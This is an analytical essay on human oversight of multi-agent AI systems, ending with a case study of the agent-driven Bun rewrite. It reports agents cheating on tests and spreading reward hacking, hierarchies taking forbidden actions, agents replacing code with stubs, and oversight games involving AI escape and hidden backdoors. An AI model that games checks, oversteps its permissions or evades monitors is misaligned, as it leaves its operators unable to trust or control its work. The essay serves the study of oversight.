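Most chains are still short. Of 7,244 sessions with Claude Code and Codex, 7.8% involved a subagent, and in none did a subagent have subagents of its own. In Rong He's model, only two or three tiers are best for tasks of the size in those sessions, because each extra tier loses so much. If that is right, companies have a commercial reason to keep chains short, which supports the view that people will stay in control by default.

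### Errors that shrink along the chain

The assumption of no recovery is too pessimistic for some chains. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents on ten subjects, from photosynthesis to the Roman Empire. The first agent answered a question, and each later agent received the question and all the earlier answers and wrote a new version. In the three-agent chains, a score for false or unsupported claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last. Of the claims tracked from one agent to the next, agents corrected 35.2% and made 7.3% worse.

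Part of this improvement comes from the choice of models. In the main runs, the first agent was always GPT-5.3, which had the worst score of the three models, and the last agent in the longer chains was always LLaMA-3-70B, which had the best. When the researchers put GPT-5.3 last, the final score was 0.326 or 0.338, a smaller gain but still better than the 0.417 for a single agent.

Factual accuracy fell from 0.789 to 0.769 along the three-agent chains because the agents also removed or corrupted some true statements. More importantly, every agent could read the original question. If each agent saw only the previous agent's output, the chain could not go back to the question to recover what was lost.

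A supervising agent can also correct a chain while it runs, but it can add to the losses if it isn't good enough at the job. Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, added a supervisor to a team of five agents that answered questions by searching for information. One common fault in such teams was a verifying agent that kept rejecting correct answers. A supervisor with no special training made the team's results worse. After training on the outcomes of its own interventions, it improved the results by 5.34 points.

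### Cheating that spreads

The assumption that losses are independent holds up less well. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with one faulty test that no correct program could pass. The instructions forbade tailoring the code to the tests and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An agent cheated if it made the faulty test pass anyway, for example by writing code that returned the expected wrong answer.

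When Vaid's agents worked alone, 7% of them cheated. Vaid then kept the model and instructions the same but let agents read a record of their teammates' work. When the record showed that a teammate's cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it cheated too, compared with 4% of those whose record contained only honest work.

In one experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents who then saw the cheat in the record cheated themselves. The reviewer was almost perfect by the measure in the formula, but the formula assumes that a loss ends when somebody catches it. Here, the rejected work stayed where other agents could read it and learn how to pass the test.

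Vaid also built 12 networks of 256 agents and planted one cheater in each network. Each agent saw the previous work of six neighbours, with no label showing whether anyone had accepted it. Among agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the first problem, the overall cheating rate rose from 11% to 30% in three rounds, but reached only 12% where honest agents posted warnings. Warnings were much less effective after the system had accepted a cheat. In a separate test with teams, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning when the record marked the cheat as accepted, compared with 20% when the cheat had no label.

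These rates come from a setting that encouraged cheating, because there was no honest way to pass. About four-fifths of the agents ran on one OpenAI model, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. Cheating therefore does not always spread, but testing one agent at a time would miss the spread in models prone to it.

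Vaid also found that a hand-over can lose a harmful tendency. Within the same conversation, agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had not seen one. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rate was 39%, close to the rate without exposure.

Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* reaches a similar view from cases outside the laboratory, including one in which a swarm of OpenAI agents secretly coordinated to hack another company. Anderson argues that safety properties often fail to carry over from single agents to groups, and that misbehaviour may appear in many copies of a model at once. If every copy loses the original intent in the same way, no copy is well placed to notice the error.

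### Goals arrive, prohibitions fade

A request usually contains both a goal and limits on how to reach it. Xu and colleagues tested whether the limits survive delegation as well as the goal does. They wrote 600 office tasks in fields such as finance, law and healthcare. In one, the user asks the agents to check pending supplier payments and draft a payment batch, and says that nobody may issue anything before the user approves. The agents have the tools to both prepare and pay the batch. Nobody attacks the system or tries to trick it.

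The researchers compared a single agent, networks of two to eight equal agents, and hierarchies in which supervising agents divided the job among workers. They counted a task as complete if the agents finished all the required steps. Averaged over five models, the results without any added protection were these:

| Arrangement | Tasks completed | Tasks with a forbidden action | Prohibition weakened or missing |
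|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 85.1% | 0.4% | does not apply |
| Networks of equals | 86.1% | 0.7% | 10.1% |
| Hierarchy, one level | 93.9% | 2.7% | 14.7% |
| Hierarchy, two levels | 98.1% | 11.7% | 10.4% |
| Hierarchy, three levels | 98.6% | 19.8% | 12.9% |

The deeper hierarchies kept to the user's goal and completed almost every task, but in up to a fifth of tasks they also did something the user had forbidden. The number of agents doesn't explain this, since a network of eight equal agents had as many workers as the deepest hierarchy and hardly ever broke a prohibition.

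The compounding formula fits these prohibitions badly because they were not lost gradually. More than seven in ten of the losses happened at the first hand-over, when the lead agent restated the task, and deeper hierarchies lost no more prohibitions than shallow ones. Xu and colleagues conclude that extra levels mainly give agents more opportunities to act on instructions that have already lost a prohibition. They caution that the deeper hierarchies also had more hand-overs and used tools more, so depth alone may not be responsible.

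How often hierarchies took forbidden actions depended heavily on the workers. GPT-5.6 Sol weakened or dropped the prohibition in 44.7% of its multi-agent runs, more than any other model, yet all-Sol hierarchies took forbidden actions in only 1.0% of tasks. When Sol led workers that ran on the cheaper GPT-5.4 Nano, the rate was 24.9%. Companies have a good reason to choose this combination, because it costs less than a team of strong models, but testing Sol alone would not reveal the problem.

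Lost instructions can't fully explain why agents break rules, though. In three-level hierarchies of Qwen3.7 Plus, agents took forbidden actions in 33.5% of tasks, but the prohibition was weaker or missing in only 1.3%. Most of the agents responsible had apparently received the prohibition and violated it. An AI judge assessed whether the prohibition had survived, and it missed about one loss in six compared with human raters, which is far too few to account for the difference.

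### Narrowing authority at each step

A written prohibition can get lost or be ignored, so engineers can have software enforce it. Under a long-standing rule in computer security, anyone who delegates authority may pass on all or part of it but never add to it. If the billing firm's lead agent is allowed to read invoices and draft reminders, it can give a subagent permission only to read the invoices. The subagent can't authorise a third agent to send reminders, because it doesn't have that permission itself.

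Xu and colleagues built a version of this. Software turns the user's request into a policy, *P*₀, with a rule for every tool. The rule says what the agents may use the tool for, and whether they may use it now, only after the user approves, or never. At each hand-over the delegating agent writes a new policy that can match or tighten the old one, so that after *k* hand-overs

*P*ₖ ⊑ … ⊑ *P*₁ ⊑ *P*₀

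where ⊑ means "allows no more than". A monitor checks every use of a tool against the latest policy.

Under such a policy, a subagent with authority over only one project directory could not have deleted the Codex user's home directory, however badly it misread its instructions. The method eliminated forbidden actions in every combination of models tested.

The monitor also blocked up to 54.5% of the necessary actions that agents attempted, and the completion rate fell by as much as 36.3 percentage points. The delegating agents couldn't foresee what later agents would need, so they tightened the policy too far. The prohibitions survived at the expense of the goal, which is also part of the operator's intent.

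Overall, a better alternative was a monitor that kept the original policy outside the chain and checked every action against it, ignoring what the agents had told each other. This reduced forbidden actions for every combination of models but did not quite eliminate them. It blocked at most 3.5% of necessary actions and lowered completion by 1.6 points on average. As in the chains that Jamshidi and colleagues studied, it helped to go back to the original request instead of relying on a retelling.

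Neither method can enforce a limit the user never stated, such as the billing firm's need to keep old tax records. An AI agent writes the policy using only the request and the list of tools. Every prohibition in these tests was explicit.

Authority also determines only which actions an agent may take, not whether it does them well. An agent with permission to send reminders can send them to customers who have already paid. Vaid's agents cheated using only permission to read files, write code, run tests and submit the result, all of which they needed for honest work.

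The monitor requested confirmation when its assessment was uncertain or the policy required approval. In the main tests, the researchers' software approved all of these requests automatically, but at the billing firm somebody would have to read them.

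## Whether people can check the work: speed, volume and skill

Oversight means watching, reviewing and correcting a system's work, either as it happens or afterward. It keeps an operator in control only if the people doing it have enough time, attention and knowledge for the amount of work the system produces. A monitoring program that is unsure about an agent's action can refer it to a person, but that person can read only so many requests in a day. Code reviewers and people who answer security alarms face the same limit.

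### A loop with limited capacity

Oversight is a control loop that includes a person. *A Model of Integrated Information Processing in Human-AI Interaction* (Schrills and Franke, 2026) gives the example of a technician who turns dials to keep an industrial oven at the right temperature. An outdated or distorted thermometer reading spoils every later step, however skilled the technician is. The loop also fails if none of the dials can correct the temperature.

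The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby set out the law of requisite variety in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Under this law, a controller needs at least as many distinct responses as there are disturbances it must cancel, provided that no response cancels more than one. Suppose the billing firm's customers leave invoices unpaid for three reasons.

| Why the invoice is unpaid | Send a reminder | Correct the bill | Offer instalments |
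|---|---|---|---|
| The customer forgot | Paid | Unpaid | Unpaid |
| The bill is wrong | Unpaid | Paid | Unpaid |
| The customer is short of cash | Unpaid | Unpaid | Paid |

With all three responses, the firm can collect every debt. If its software can only send reminders and correct bills, customers who are short of cash will not pay. In a more general version of the law, different disturbances always lead to different outcomes if the response is the same. With *D* disturbances and *R* responses, there are then at least *D*/*R* possible outcomes, so a controller with 3 responses to 12 disturbances cannot reduce the number of outcomes below 4.

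Besides having enough responses, the firm has to find out why each customer hasn't paid. But the law doesn't require a reviewer to have a separate response for every mistake an agent could make. One broad response, such as stopping the agent and restoring yesterday's files, can undo thousands of different mistakes. That would fix a botched edit, but it wouldn't undo the harm once a stranger has copied the customers' bank details.

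Some measures act before anyone has to notice a mistake. *Limits of Safe AI Deployment* (Manheim and Homewood, 2025) calls these "control" and distinguishes them from oversight. This sense of "control" is narrower than setting and achieving goals. It covers technical and operational measures that prevent failures before or during a system's work, such as a sandbox or a limit on the dose a medical pump can deliver. Oversight detects failures, remedies them, or gives people a reason to avoid the next one. An alarm about odd behaviour is oversight, and it can prevent a failure only if somebody can then use a control such as a shutdown command.

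Preventive limits can work at machine speed and do not depend on anyone staying alert, but oversight has to cover whatever they leave out. For an agent tidying a folder, they leave out most of what the owner cares about.

### How much a reviewer misses

Suppose an agent writes 5,000 lines of code a day, with ten flaws in random places, and a reviewer has time to read 500 lines. Even if the reviewer spots every flaw in those lines, each flaw has a 90% chance of being somewhere else. The chance of missing all ten is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. More generally, if the reviewer reads a share *r* of the work and notices a share *d* of the flaws in it, the chance of missing all *m* flaws is

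(1 − *rd*)^*m*

| Flaws in the work | Reads a tenth, notices every flaw there | Reads a tenth, notices half the flaws there |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 95% |
| 10 | 35% | 60% |
| 50 | 0.5% | 8% |

Reading a sample is a good way to learn that work is full of flaws, but it is likely to miss any particular flaw. If a day's work contains ten flaws, a perfect reviewer who reads a tenth of it finds one on average and leaves nine undiscovered.

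Now suppose the agent writes ten times as much code, just as carefully. The reviewer still reads 500 lines, which is now 1% of the total, and misses all 100 flaws with a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%. The reviewer would notice almost no change, because they still find one flaw a day on average, but 99 flaws now get through instead of nine.

Real flaws are rarely spread at random. If all ten are in one file and the reviewer picks a tenth of the files at random, the chance of missing them all goes back up to 90%. But good reviewers start with the code that handles payments and permissions, and if most of the dangerous flaws are there, reading a tenth of the program may be enough to catch most of them.

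The amount of AI-written code is growing. The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI* reports that, by Google's own figures, the share rose from 25% in October 2024 to 50% by autumn 2025 and has since reached 75%, with developers reviewing the code. These are shares, so they don't show how many lines each reviewer has to check. But Google also completed one complex code migration six times faster than it could have a year earlier, and people who check such work must either speed up too or check less of it.

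### Stopping in time

For oversight to work, people must also be able to notice a problem, decide what to do and act before the system does serious harm. Wiener's driver reacts too late, after the car has hit the wall, and the people in 16 of Yan's 30 episodes noticed the problem only after the damage.

Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, looked for such delays inside a composite AI company that they assembled from public documents. The company's engineers use a coding agent on the company's own software. It has sensible safeguards, including automated monitoring, sandboxes for at least some agents, and human review before code joins the main codebase. The researchers analysed it using safety engineering methods for finding accidents that can happen even when no single part breaks.

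One hazard they identified is a shutdown order that arrives after the agent has done the harm. The safety team was right to give the order, and the agent shuts down, but too late to prevent the harm. The team may have waited for internal approval, or the warning may have sat in a queue.

Anthropic and OpenAI both describe monitoring that examines an agent's session after it ends, so a reviewer can accept code before a warning about it arrives. The public documents mention a monitoring delay of 30 minutes, during which an agent that acts every five seconds would take 360 actions. The documents also name somebody with the authority to expand an AI system's deployment but nobody with the authority to reduce it, although the companies may have such people without saying so.

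Carlucci and colleagues had no access to any company's operations, so they describe ways oversight could fail rather than failures they observed. Some of the delays have ordinary remedies. A company can refuse to merge code until the monitor has finished, and it can keep old versions so that a late correction still works. As Manheim and Homewood point out, banks catch some fraud only after it has happened. The banks can often still reverse the payment. But these remedies take time, and saving time was much of the reason for using the agent.

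Google's safety report on Gemini 3 Pro includes among its threat models AI progress so fast that human oversight and governance would struggle to respond in time.

### When the system outclasses its overseer

A reviewer with plenty of time may still be unable to recognise a bad result. One proposed remedy is "scalable oversight", in which people use weaker AI systems they trust to supervise stronger ones they don't. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025) tests how the success of this approach depends on the gap in ability between the two systems, using four games in which one language model acts as the overseer and another tries to defeat it.

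- In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the one hidden killer among them. The villagers are the overseers.
- In Debate, a judge hears two models argue opposite sides and picks the correct one.
- In Backdoor Code, the overseer inspects a program in which its opponent may have hidden a fault.
- In Wargames, the overseer tries to stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company, and a third model decides what happens.

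The researchers rated the players with Elo scores, the system used for ranking chess players. If the overseer's score in a game is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the opponent's is *E*<sub>H</sub>, the overseer wins with probability

*p* = 1 / (1 + 10^((*E*<sub>H</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400))

The overseer has a 50% chance of winning when the scores are equal, 24% when it trails by 200 points, and 9% when it trails by 400. Each model also has a score for general ability, and the study fitted curves showing how much play in each role improves as that score rises.

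Oversight can proceed in stages. The trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which, if it passes, checks a stronger one still. Smaller gaps make each stage easier to win, but the overseers must win them all, so the probabilities multiply. Suppose the game favours the overseer by 200 points when both sides are equally able, and the system to be checked is 500 points more able. Checking it directly leaves the overseer 300 points behind, with a 15% chance of success. Splitting the gap into two equal stages raises the chance to 18%, but with three it falls to 16%.

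Engels and colleagues calculated that, with a gap of 400 points in general ability, staged oversight would succeed 51.7% of the time in Debate, 13.5% in Mafia, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The rates fall further for stronger systems. For comparison, the United States requires aircraft to have a fatality rate below one in 100,000 per hour.

The differences between the games matter as much as the low figures. In Debate, extra capability made judges better at judging but did not make debaters better at misleading them, so the outcome depends partly on how people design the check. In Backdoor Code, extra capability helped the attacker more than the inspector. This was because more capable attackers were more likely to write a sabotaged program that still passed its ordinary tests, not because they were better at hiding the faults.

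These were language models of 2025 or earlier playing simplified games, and the planted faults were often obvious to people. The opponents were also trying to win. An agent that makes an honest mistake doesn't try to hide it, so overseers' success rates should be higher than these in most everyday work. The debate result may not hold for two advanced debaters, who might cooperate to deceive the judge. Still, a person's ability stays roughly constant while models improve, so the gap in ability widens between models and the people who check their work unaided.

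### Skills that fade

Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied industrial control rooms, argued in *Ironies of Automation* (1983) that automation can weaken the skills it still depends on. Designers automate what they can and leave the operator to watch the machine and take over when it fails. But people get worse at tasks they no longer practise, and operators have to take over in unusual situations, which call for the most skill. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automatic systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

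Schrills and Franke think AI makes these old problems worse without changing their basic structure. *The oversight paradox*, a World Economic Forum opinion article, goes further and argues that better AI can weaken oversight, because reviewers get less practice as the system does more of the work. It cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots followed faulty prompts or failed to act on problems the automation had missed. Their error rate was around 55%, even though they had the information they needed to catch the mistakes. It also gives the hypothetical example of a lawyer who spends two years reviewing contracts drafted by AI and gradually gets worse at noticing what a contract has left out.

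An experiment with programmers bears more directly on lost skill than the pilots' errors, which are evidence of misplaced trust, or the example of the lawyer, which is hypothetical. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) asked 52 developers, most of them junior, to complete tasks with a Python library that was new to them. Half could use an AI assistant. In a quiz straight afterwards, without the assistant, the developers who had used it scored 50% on average, compared with 67% for those who had written the code by hand. The developers who used the assistant had finished the tasks only slightly faster, and the difference could have been chance.

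People who asked the assistant to explain things scored much better than those who had it write the code, though they may already have been keener to learn. The experiment was small, and it measured how well people learn a new skill in about an hour, not how an expert's skill changes over years. But overseers have to learn their skills too, and a junior developer who has an assistant write the code gets less practice at the reading and debugging that a reviewer needs.

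Losing a skill does not always weaken control. Few programmers today can write machine code, and compilers are reliable enough that few need to. The loss is dangerous where people still have to catch the system's mistakes. Airlines have pilots regularly fly without the autopilot to keep their skills, and the World Economic Forum article recommends something similar for people who work with AI. A software firm would have to pay for this practice now to avoid errors it may never see, so we shouldn't expect firms to do it by default.

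### How much people check in practice

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new Claude Code users let the agent act without approving each step in about 20% of sessions, while users with about 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40%. The experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with about 5% for new users.

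The interruptions suggest that at least some people still supervise an agent after they get used to it, though others may grow careless. Those who still supervise have stopped approving every step, but they watch the work as a whole and step in when it goes wrong. This is a sensible use of limited attention if the agent's mistakes are visible and reversible. It offers little protection against an action that does its damage at once, and the usage figures don't show how many interruptions came in time.

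Google DeepMind says about 88% of its engineers' code changes in October 2026 still needed a human to steer the AI or contribute to the work, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (2026). Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) reports that AI research and development has not sped up significantly from end to end, and that humans remain involved even as AI automates some parts.

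This counts against the idea that people are already uninvolved at the companies where AI does the most. But the 88% measures involvement, and a person can steer an agent through a change without understanding all of it. The other 12% or so of changes went through without that involvement. At a company of Google's size, that is a lot of code, though tests or reviewers may still have checked it.

The emphasis had shifted about six weeks later, when Koray Kavukcuoglu, the head of Google DeepMind, described AI's help in building its successors as a major factor in the lab's growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). *DeepMind Says Its AI Is Helping Build Itself* (Faisal, 2026) adds that Google released four Gemini 4 models between 13 October and 18 November, and that Kavukcuoglu said the company would never fully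 drop human oversight.

The promise does not specify how good the oversight will be. Carlucci and colleagues warn that a company may upgrade its coding agent but keep using monitors it calibrated to the previous model's behaviour. If a company had a new model every week or two and used each one internally as it arrived, it would have very little time to recalibrate its monitors.

### Governing work that nobody reads in full

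People have long been responsible for work they could not inspect line by line. Company directors do not read every contract, and tax authorities do not audit every return. They rely on tests, samples, audits and other people's reviews, and this is usually good enough. Software firms use the same methods and can add AI reviewers that read every line, but each method works only under certain conditions.

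| Method | Works well when | Works badly when |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | Somebody independent of the agent can state the right result exactly | The requirement is unstated, or the agent can alter the tests |
| Random samples | Flaws are common and each does little harm | A single rare flaw could be disastrous |
| Audits after the fact | Records are complete and people can undo the damage | The harm is permanent, or the auditor cannot recognise it |
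| AI reviewers | Their blind spots differ from those of the agent they check | They share the agent's misreading of the task |

Tests are the most useful of these for code. Manheim and Homewood think that watching an AI's changes to a complex system in real time is not meaningful, because even the system's developers often don't understand what a change will affect. They accept that unit tests, which test small parts of a program separately, can check such changes, and that formal methods can sometimes guarantee them. In the Bun rewrite, the engineer relied on tests and AI reviewers.

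Tests are less useful if agents write them. Carlucci and colleagues describe a cycle in which an agent adds code, tests and documentation to a codebase, and later agents learn from these what normal work looks like. If the agent is consistently biased, the bias gradually enters the tests that should catch it. Keeping some tests out of the agents' reach breaks the cycle, but then people have to write and maintain them.

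Reviewers, human or AI, also do better if they see the work before the agent's explanation of it. A reviewer who reads the explanation first tends to check whether the code does what the agent says, and may not ask whether it should do that at all. Carlucci and colleagues expect this to affect careful reviewers as well as hurried ones. In the security tests, Mythos 5's written reasoning misled Anthropic's monitor in much the same way.

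Ordinary commercial pressure can weaken all of these checks together. Exceptions to permission rules accumulate, somebody deletes a monitoring rule because it has never caught anything, and the same number of reviewers has to check much more code. Each decision may be reasonable, but they all respond to the same pressures and reduce the margin for error, so layers meant to back each other up can all miss the same problem. Carlucci and colleagues want developers to track a few numbers that would show this happening, such as the time from a warning to an intervention, the amount of agent-written code per reviewer, and the number and age of exceptions.

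A company can also test its reviewers by planting flaws in the work and counting how many they find. Suppose it plants ten, and the reviewers find eight of them along with 20 real ones. If real flaws are as easy to find as planted ones, the reviewers are catching about 80%, so the work contained about 25 real flaws and about five remain. But a capable agent's mistakes may be harder to notice than any that people think to plant, in which case more than five remain.

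## A worked case: the Bun rewrite of 2026

In May 2026, AI agents directed by a single engineer translated Bun, a program of more than half a million lines, from one programming language to another. Eleven days after starting, he made the result the project's main version. Bun runs JavaScript, the language of web pages, outside a browser. It also installs other people's code, runs tests, and bundles a project's files into a few. People download it more than 22 million times a month, and Anthropic's Claude Code runs on it.

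The engineer was Bun's creator, Jarred Sumner, and most of what outsiders know about the work comes from him. Sumner (2026) discloses in *Rewriting Bun in Rust* that Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025, that he works there, and that he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 for much of the job. His employer sells the agents whose success he describes, though anyone can inspect the code.

### Why the code moved

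Sumner wrote the first version of Bun in Zig, a compiled language that, like C, makes the programmer manage memory. A JavaScript engine automatically frees the memory of values that the program no longer needs. Bun mixes the two, so for each piece of memory its programmers had to work out whether the Zig code or the JavaScript engine should free it, and when, and make sure it was freed only once. Bun could crash if they freed memory too early, and it used more and more memory if they forgot to free it.

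In Zig, programmers write the clean-up instruction at every place that needs one. Rust's compiler inserts most of the clean-up itself. Outside blocks marked "unsafe", it also rejects code that uses memory after freeing it. The team could have stayed with Zig and relied on a strict style guide, but reviewers would have had to enforce it by reading the code.

Sumner estimated that rewriting Bun by hand would take three engineers who knew the code about a year, and users would get no fixes or new features in the meantime. Rewrites also tend to take longer than planned. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a rewrite planned for nine months can take 18 months or even more than two years, because the old program keeps gaining features that the new one must copy. Sumner says the team would never have done the rewrite by hand, and would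 have gone on fixing the same kinds of bug one at a time.

Agents therefore increased people's control by putting a previously unreachable goal within reach. They also made it easier to change course. Willison (2026), a programmer who has followed the project on his blog, quotes the software developer Mitchell Hashimoto as saying that Bun could now be in almost any language within a week or two, and that Rust is expendable too.

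### How 64 agents did the work

Sumner wanted a mechanical translation, with the same structure and behaviour as the Zig version, that his team could tidy up later. He spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to express Bun's Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude wrote up the results as a porting guide. Agents then went through the code and listed how long each piece of data has to stay in memory, which is information that Rust requires but Zig code doesn't include. Sumner read over the guide and the list himself.

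He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. One agent translated each file, two more looked for faults in the translation, and a fourth applied their corrections. At the peak, 16 of these groups were working at once, for a total of 64 agents.

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Zig code, without comments | 535,496 lines |
| Time from start to merge | 11 days (3 to 14 May) |
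| Lines added by the merged change | 1,009,272 |
| Assertions in the test suite on Linux | 1,386,826 |
| Tests skipped or deleted | 0 |
| Cost at Anthropic's public prices | about $165,000 |

The reviewing agents saw only the changed code, not the writer's reasoning, and had instructions to assume the code was wrong. In the published version of the post, Sumner gives an example of a bug they caught. Some new code passed a connection to a library, which would close it a moment later. But Rust's automatic clean-up would have freed the connection's memory immediately, so the library would have used freed memory and then freed it a second time. The code had compiled and looked plausible.

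When the agents made a mistake, Sumner's rule was to fix the process that had produced the code and let the agents correct the code itself. A better instruction can correct hundreds of files with the same fault, while a manual edit corrects only one.

About two minutes into the full run, he needed the rule. The agents shared one copy of the project and used Git, a program that records versions of files. One agent ran a command that sets aside all unsaved changes, another restored set-aside changes, and a third command discarded unsaved changes. Each command would have been harmless for a programmer working alone, but the agents were undoing one another's work. Sumner had the instructions changed to forbid every Git command except those that save a specific file. He also split the agents among four separate copies of the project to speed up the work.

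Sumner later asked the agents to get all the parts of the program to compile, and they began replacing functions that wouldn't compile with empty stand-ins. Some of them also wrote long comments explaining why a workaround was acceptable. He told the reviewers to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to justify it, and within a few hours the agents had stopped doing both.

Written rules were enough for these problems, but not for some of Bun's tests, which deliberately use up a computer's network connections or start thousands of processes. Sumner says these tests needed "stronger isolation than 'please'", so the team used the operating system to cap their memory and processing power. The machine still ran out of disk space and crashed several times.

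The first complete draft produced about 16,000 compiler errors, which the agents divided among themselves. Once the program ran, 972 test files failed, and two days later only 23 did. Sumner merged the new version after every test passed on all six combinations of operating system and processor that the team checks. He also confirmed that the tests were really running.

### Where the translation went wrong

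By July, the team knew of 19 regressions, things that had worked in the Zig version and no longer did, and had fixed all of them. That is about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig. Most came from code that looked the same in both languages but meant different things. Simplified, the clearest example is this pair of lines:

```
Zig     assert(insertStale(file) == expected);
Rust    debug_assert!(insert_stale(file) == expected);
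```

Both lines add a file to a list and check that it is in the expected place. Bun uses the list to update a web page while its programmer is still editing it. In Zig, `assert` is an ordinary function, so the program has to add the file before it can check the result. Rust's `debug_assert!` is meant only for testing, so the compiler removes the entire line from release builds, including the part that adds the file. The feature therefore worked in test builds but failed for some users of the released version.

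Two AI reviewers had examined every line, and both missed this bug. They ran on the same model as the writer, so they could easily share its misreading. As with the Linux flaw that GCC exposed, the compiler followed its language's rules exactly.

Another regression came from a placeholder value. When setting the size of a block of memory, an agent wrote 64 where the Zig code had 2,048 and commented that the real value would come in a later phase, but it was never added. This cut the number of file names Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and some real projects needed more than that. The smaller limit also exposed an old error that the agents had copied from the Zig code, in which Bun could write just past the end of a list. Rust checked the position and stopped the program. The team had built the Zig version for macOS and Linux without such checks.

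The rewrite also fixed 128 bugs in the last Zig version, by Sumner's count, ranging from crashes to help text in the wrong colour. One bug leaked about 3 megabytes of memory every time Bun bundled a project. After bundling a project 2,000 times, the old version was using 6,745 megabytes and the new one 609.

Rust's protection is incomplete. In July, the code contained about 13,000 "unsafe" markers covering some 27,000 of its 780,000 lines, often because Bun was calling a library written in C or C++. Anyone looking for a memory error can now search for those markers, whereas the Zig code had none and all of it had to be considered.

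### Who read it

At an assumed 400 lines an hour, one person would need about 2,500 hours to read all the added lines, which is more than a year of full-time work. At their fastest, the agents wrote 1,300 lines a minute, and each minute's output would take that person over three hours to read.

Sumner says he read a lot of the code, with the Zig and Rust side by side, but not how much. If he had read for eight hours a day, he could have covered about 35,000 lines in the 11 days, or 3.5% of the total. If the 19 regressions were scattered at random, each in a single line, he would have had about a 51% chance of missing them all, even if he recognised every fault he saw.

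He spent much of his effort checking whether the reviewing agents caught real differences between the two versions and enforced the porting guide. This was a sensible use of the time, but it also means that people have probably never read most of the new Bun's code.

### What people made of it

Some observers saw the rewrite as a small model of gradual disempowerment, in which people slowly lose influence as AI takes over what they used to do. Bun's developers had once known their code line by line. When agents began doing the typing, the developers still knew the language and its hidden assumptions. After the rewrite, they had a million lines that nobody had typed, which they supervised through tests and more agents. Many other programs depend on Bun, so any consequences would spread to them.

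Others thought the opposite, since one engineer had just done what used to take a team a year. They thought that skill at reading and writing code may fade, but that people replace it with skill at a higher level of abstraction, as they did when computers took over calculation. The reply was that gradual disempowerment always looks like empowerment up close, because nobody would hand over work unless it helped them.

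That answer is fair, but it weakens Bun as an example. If we would expect Sumner to gain whether or not people in general are losing influence, the rewrite is poor evidence for either view, and the argument has to rest on what happens to many organisations at once.

Another reply was that programmers have always shipped code they didn't understand, for instance by pasting in barely read answers from websites. This is true, but whoever wrote the pasted code usually understood it. The Bun rewrite is comparable, since people understood the Zig original and the Rust version follows it closely.

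The most pointed criticism came from Andrew Kelley, who created Zig. In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026) asks why Sumner complains of so many bugs in the Zig code if Bun's tests are good enough to catch everything. If the tests missed those bugs, passing them is not enough to show that a million lines no person has reviewed are correct.

Part of the answer is that the tests in the rewrite only had to check whether the new version behaved like the old one. They are written in TypeScript, a form of JavaScript that Bun runs, so the team could run the same tests on both versions. Even tests that do this well can miss an old memory error that both versions share. The team relied on Rust's compiler to catch many memory errors, because it rejects them in safe code whether or not anyone has written a test.

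Much of Kelley's objection still holds. If a new fault is not a memory error and is in a part of Bun that no test covers, only the AI reviewers can catch it before release. The `debug_assert!` line was such a fault, and users found it before the team did. Kelley called the code "unreviewed", which is true of most of it if only human review counts, but agents did review it.

Kelley also disputes some of the credit that Sumner gives to Rust. He says that Zig supports the optimisation behind Bun's extra speed, that the work to make Bun smaller had nothing to do with the new language, and that projects fix bugs mainly by spending time on them. The two also disagree about whether the team was testing the old version around the clock with random inputs. Sumner writes that it was, and Kelley says the team told him it wasn't. Kelley has a stake in Zig's reputation, as Sumner has in Claude's. Kelley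 still admits that he hadn't thought the technology could manage a rewrite like this, and that Sumner did it.

### How the code has fared

Claude Code has used the Rust version since 17 June, and Sumner reports that "barely anyone noticed" apart from a slightly faster start on Linux. In July, Willison found the names of 563 Rust files in his own copy of Claude Code, which convinced him that the new Bun was running on millions of devices. Prisma, a company that hosts other people's applications, had memory leaks and dropped database connections under Bun 1.3. Prisma tested the Rust version against the same failures, found that it handled them, and put it into production.

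The first stable release came on 20 August, three months after the merge. *Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) announces fixes for over 2,900 issues since version 1.3.0, and typical processor use in Claude Code fell by about half. Much of the improvement came from ordinary engineering, such as better memory allocation, so it doesn't measure what the translation achieved. But the main practical fear was that the team would be unable to change a program that nobody had written, and these results suggest that it still could.

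Bun's notes for version 1.4.1, from early September, list 202 fixes, at least 15 of which repair things that version 1.4.0 had broken. One of those bugs made web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less give up too soon. It's unclear from the notes which of the 15 bugs came from the translation and which from the many features added afterwards, so the true number of porting mistakes may well be higher than 19.

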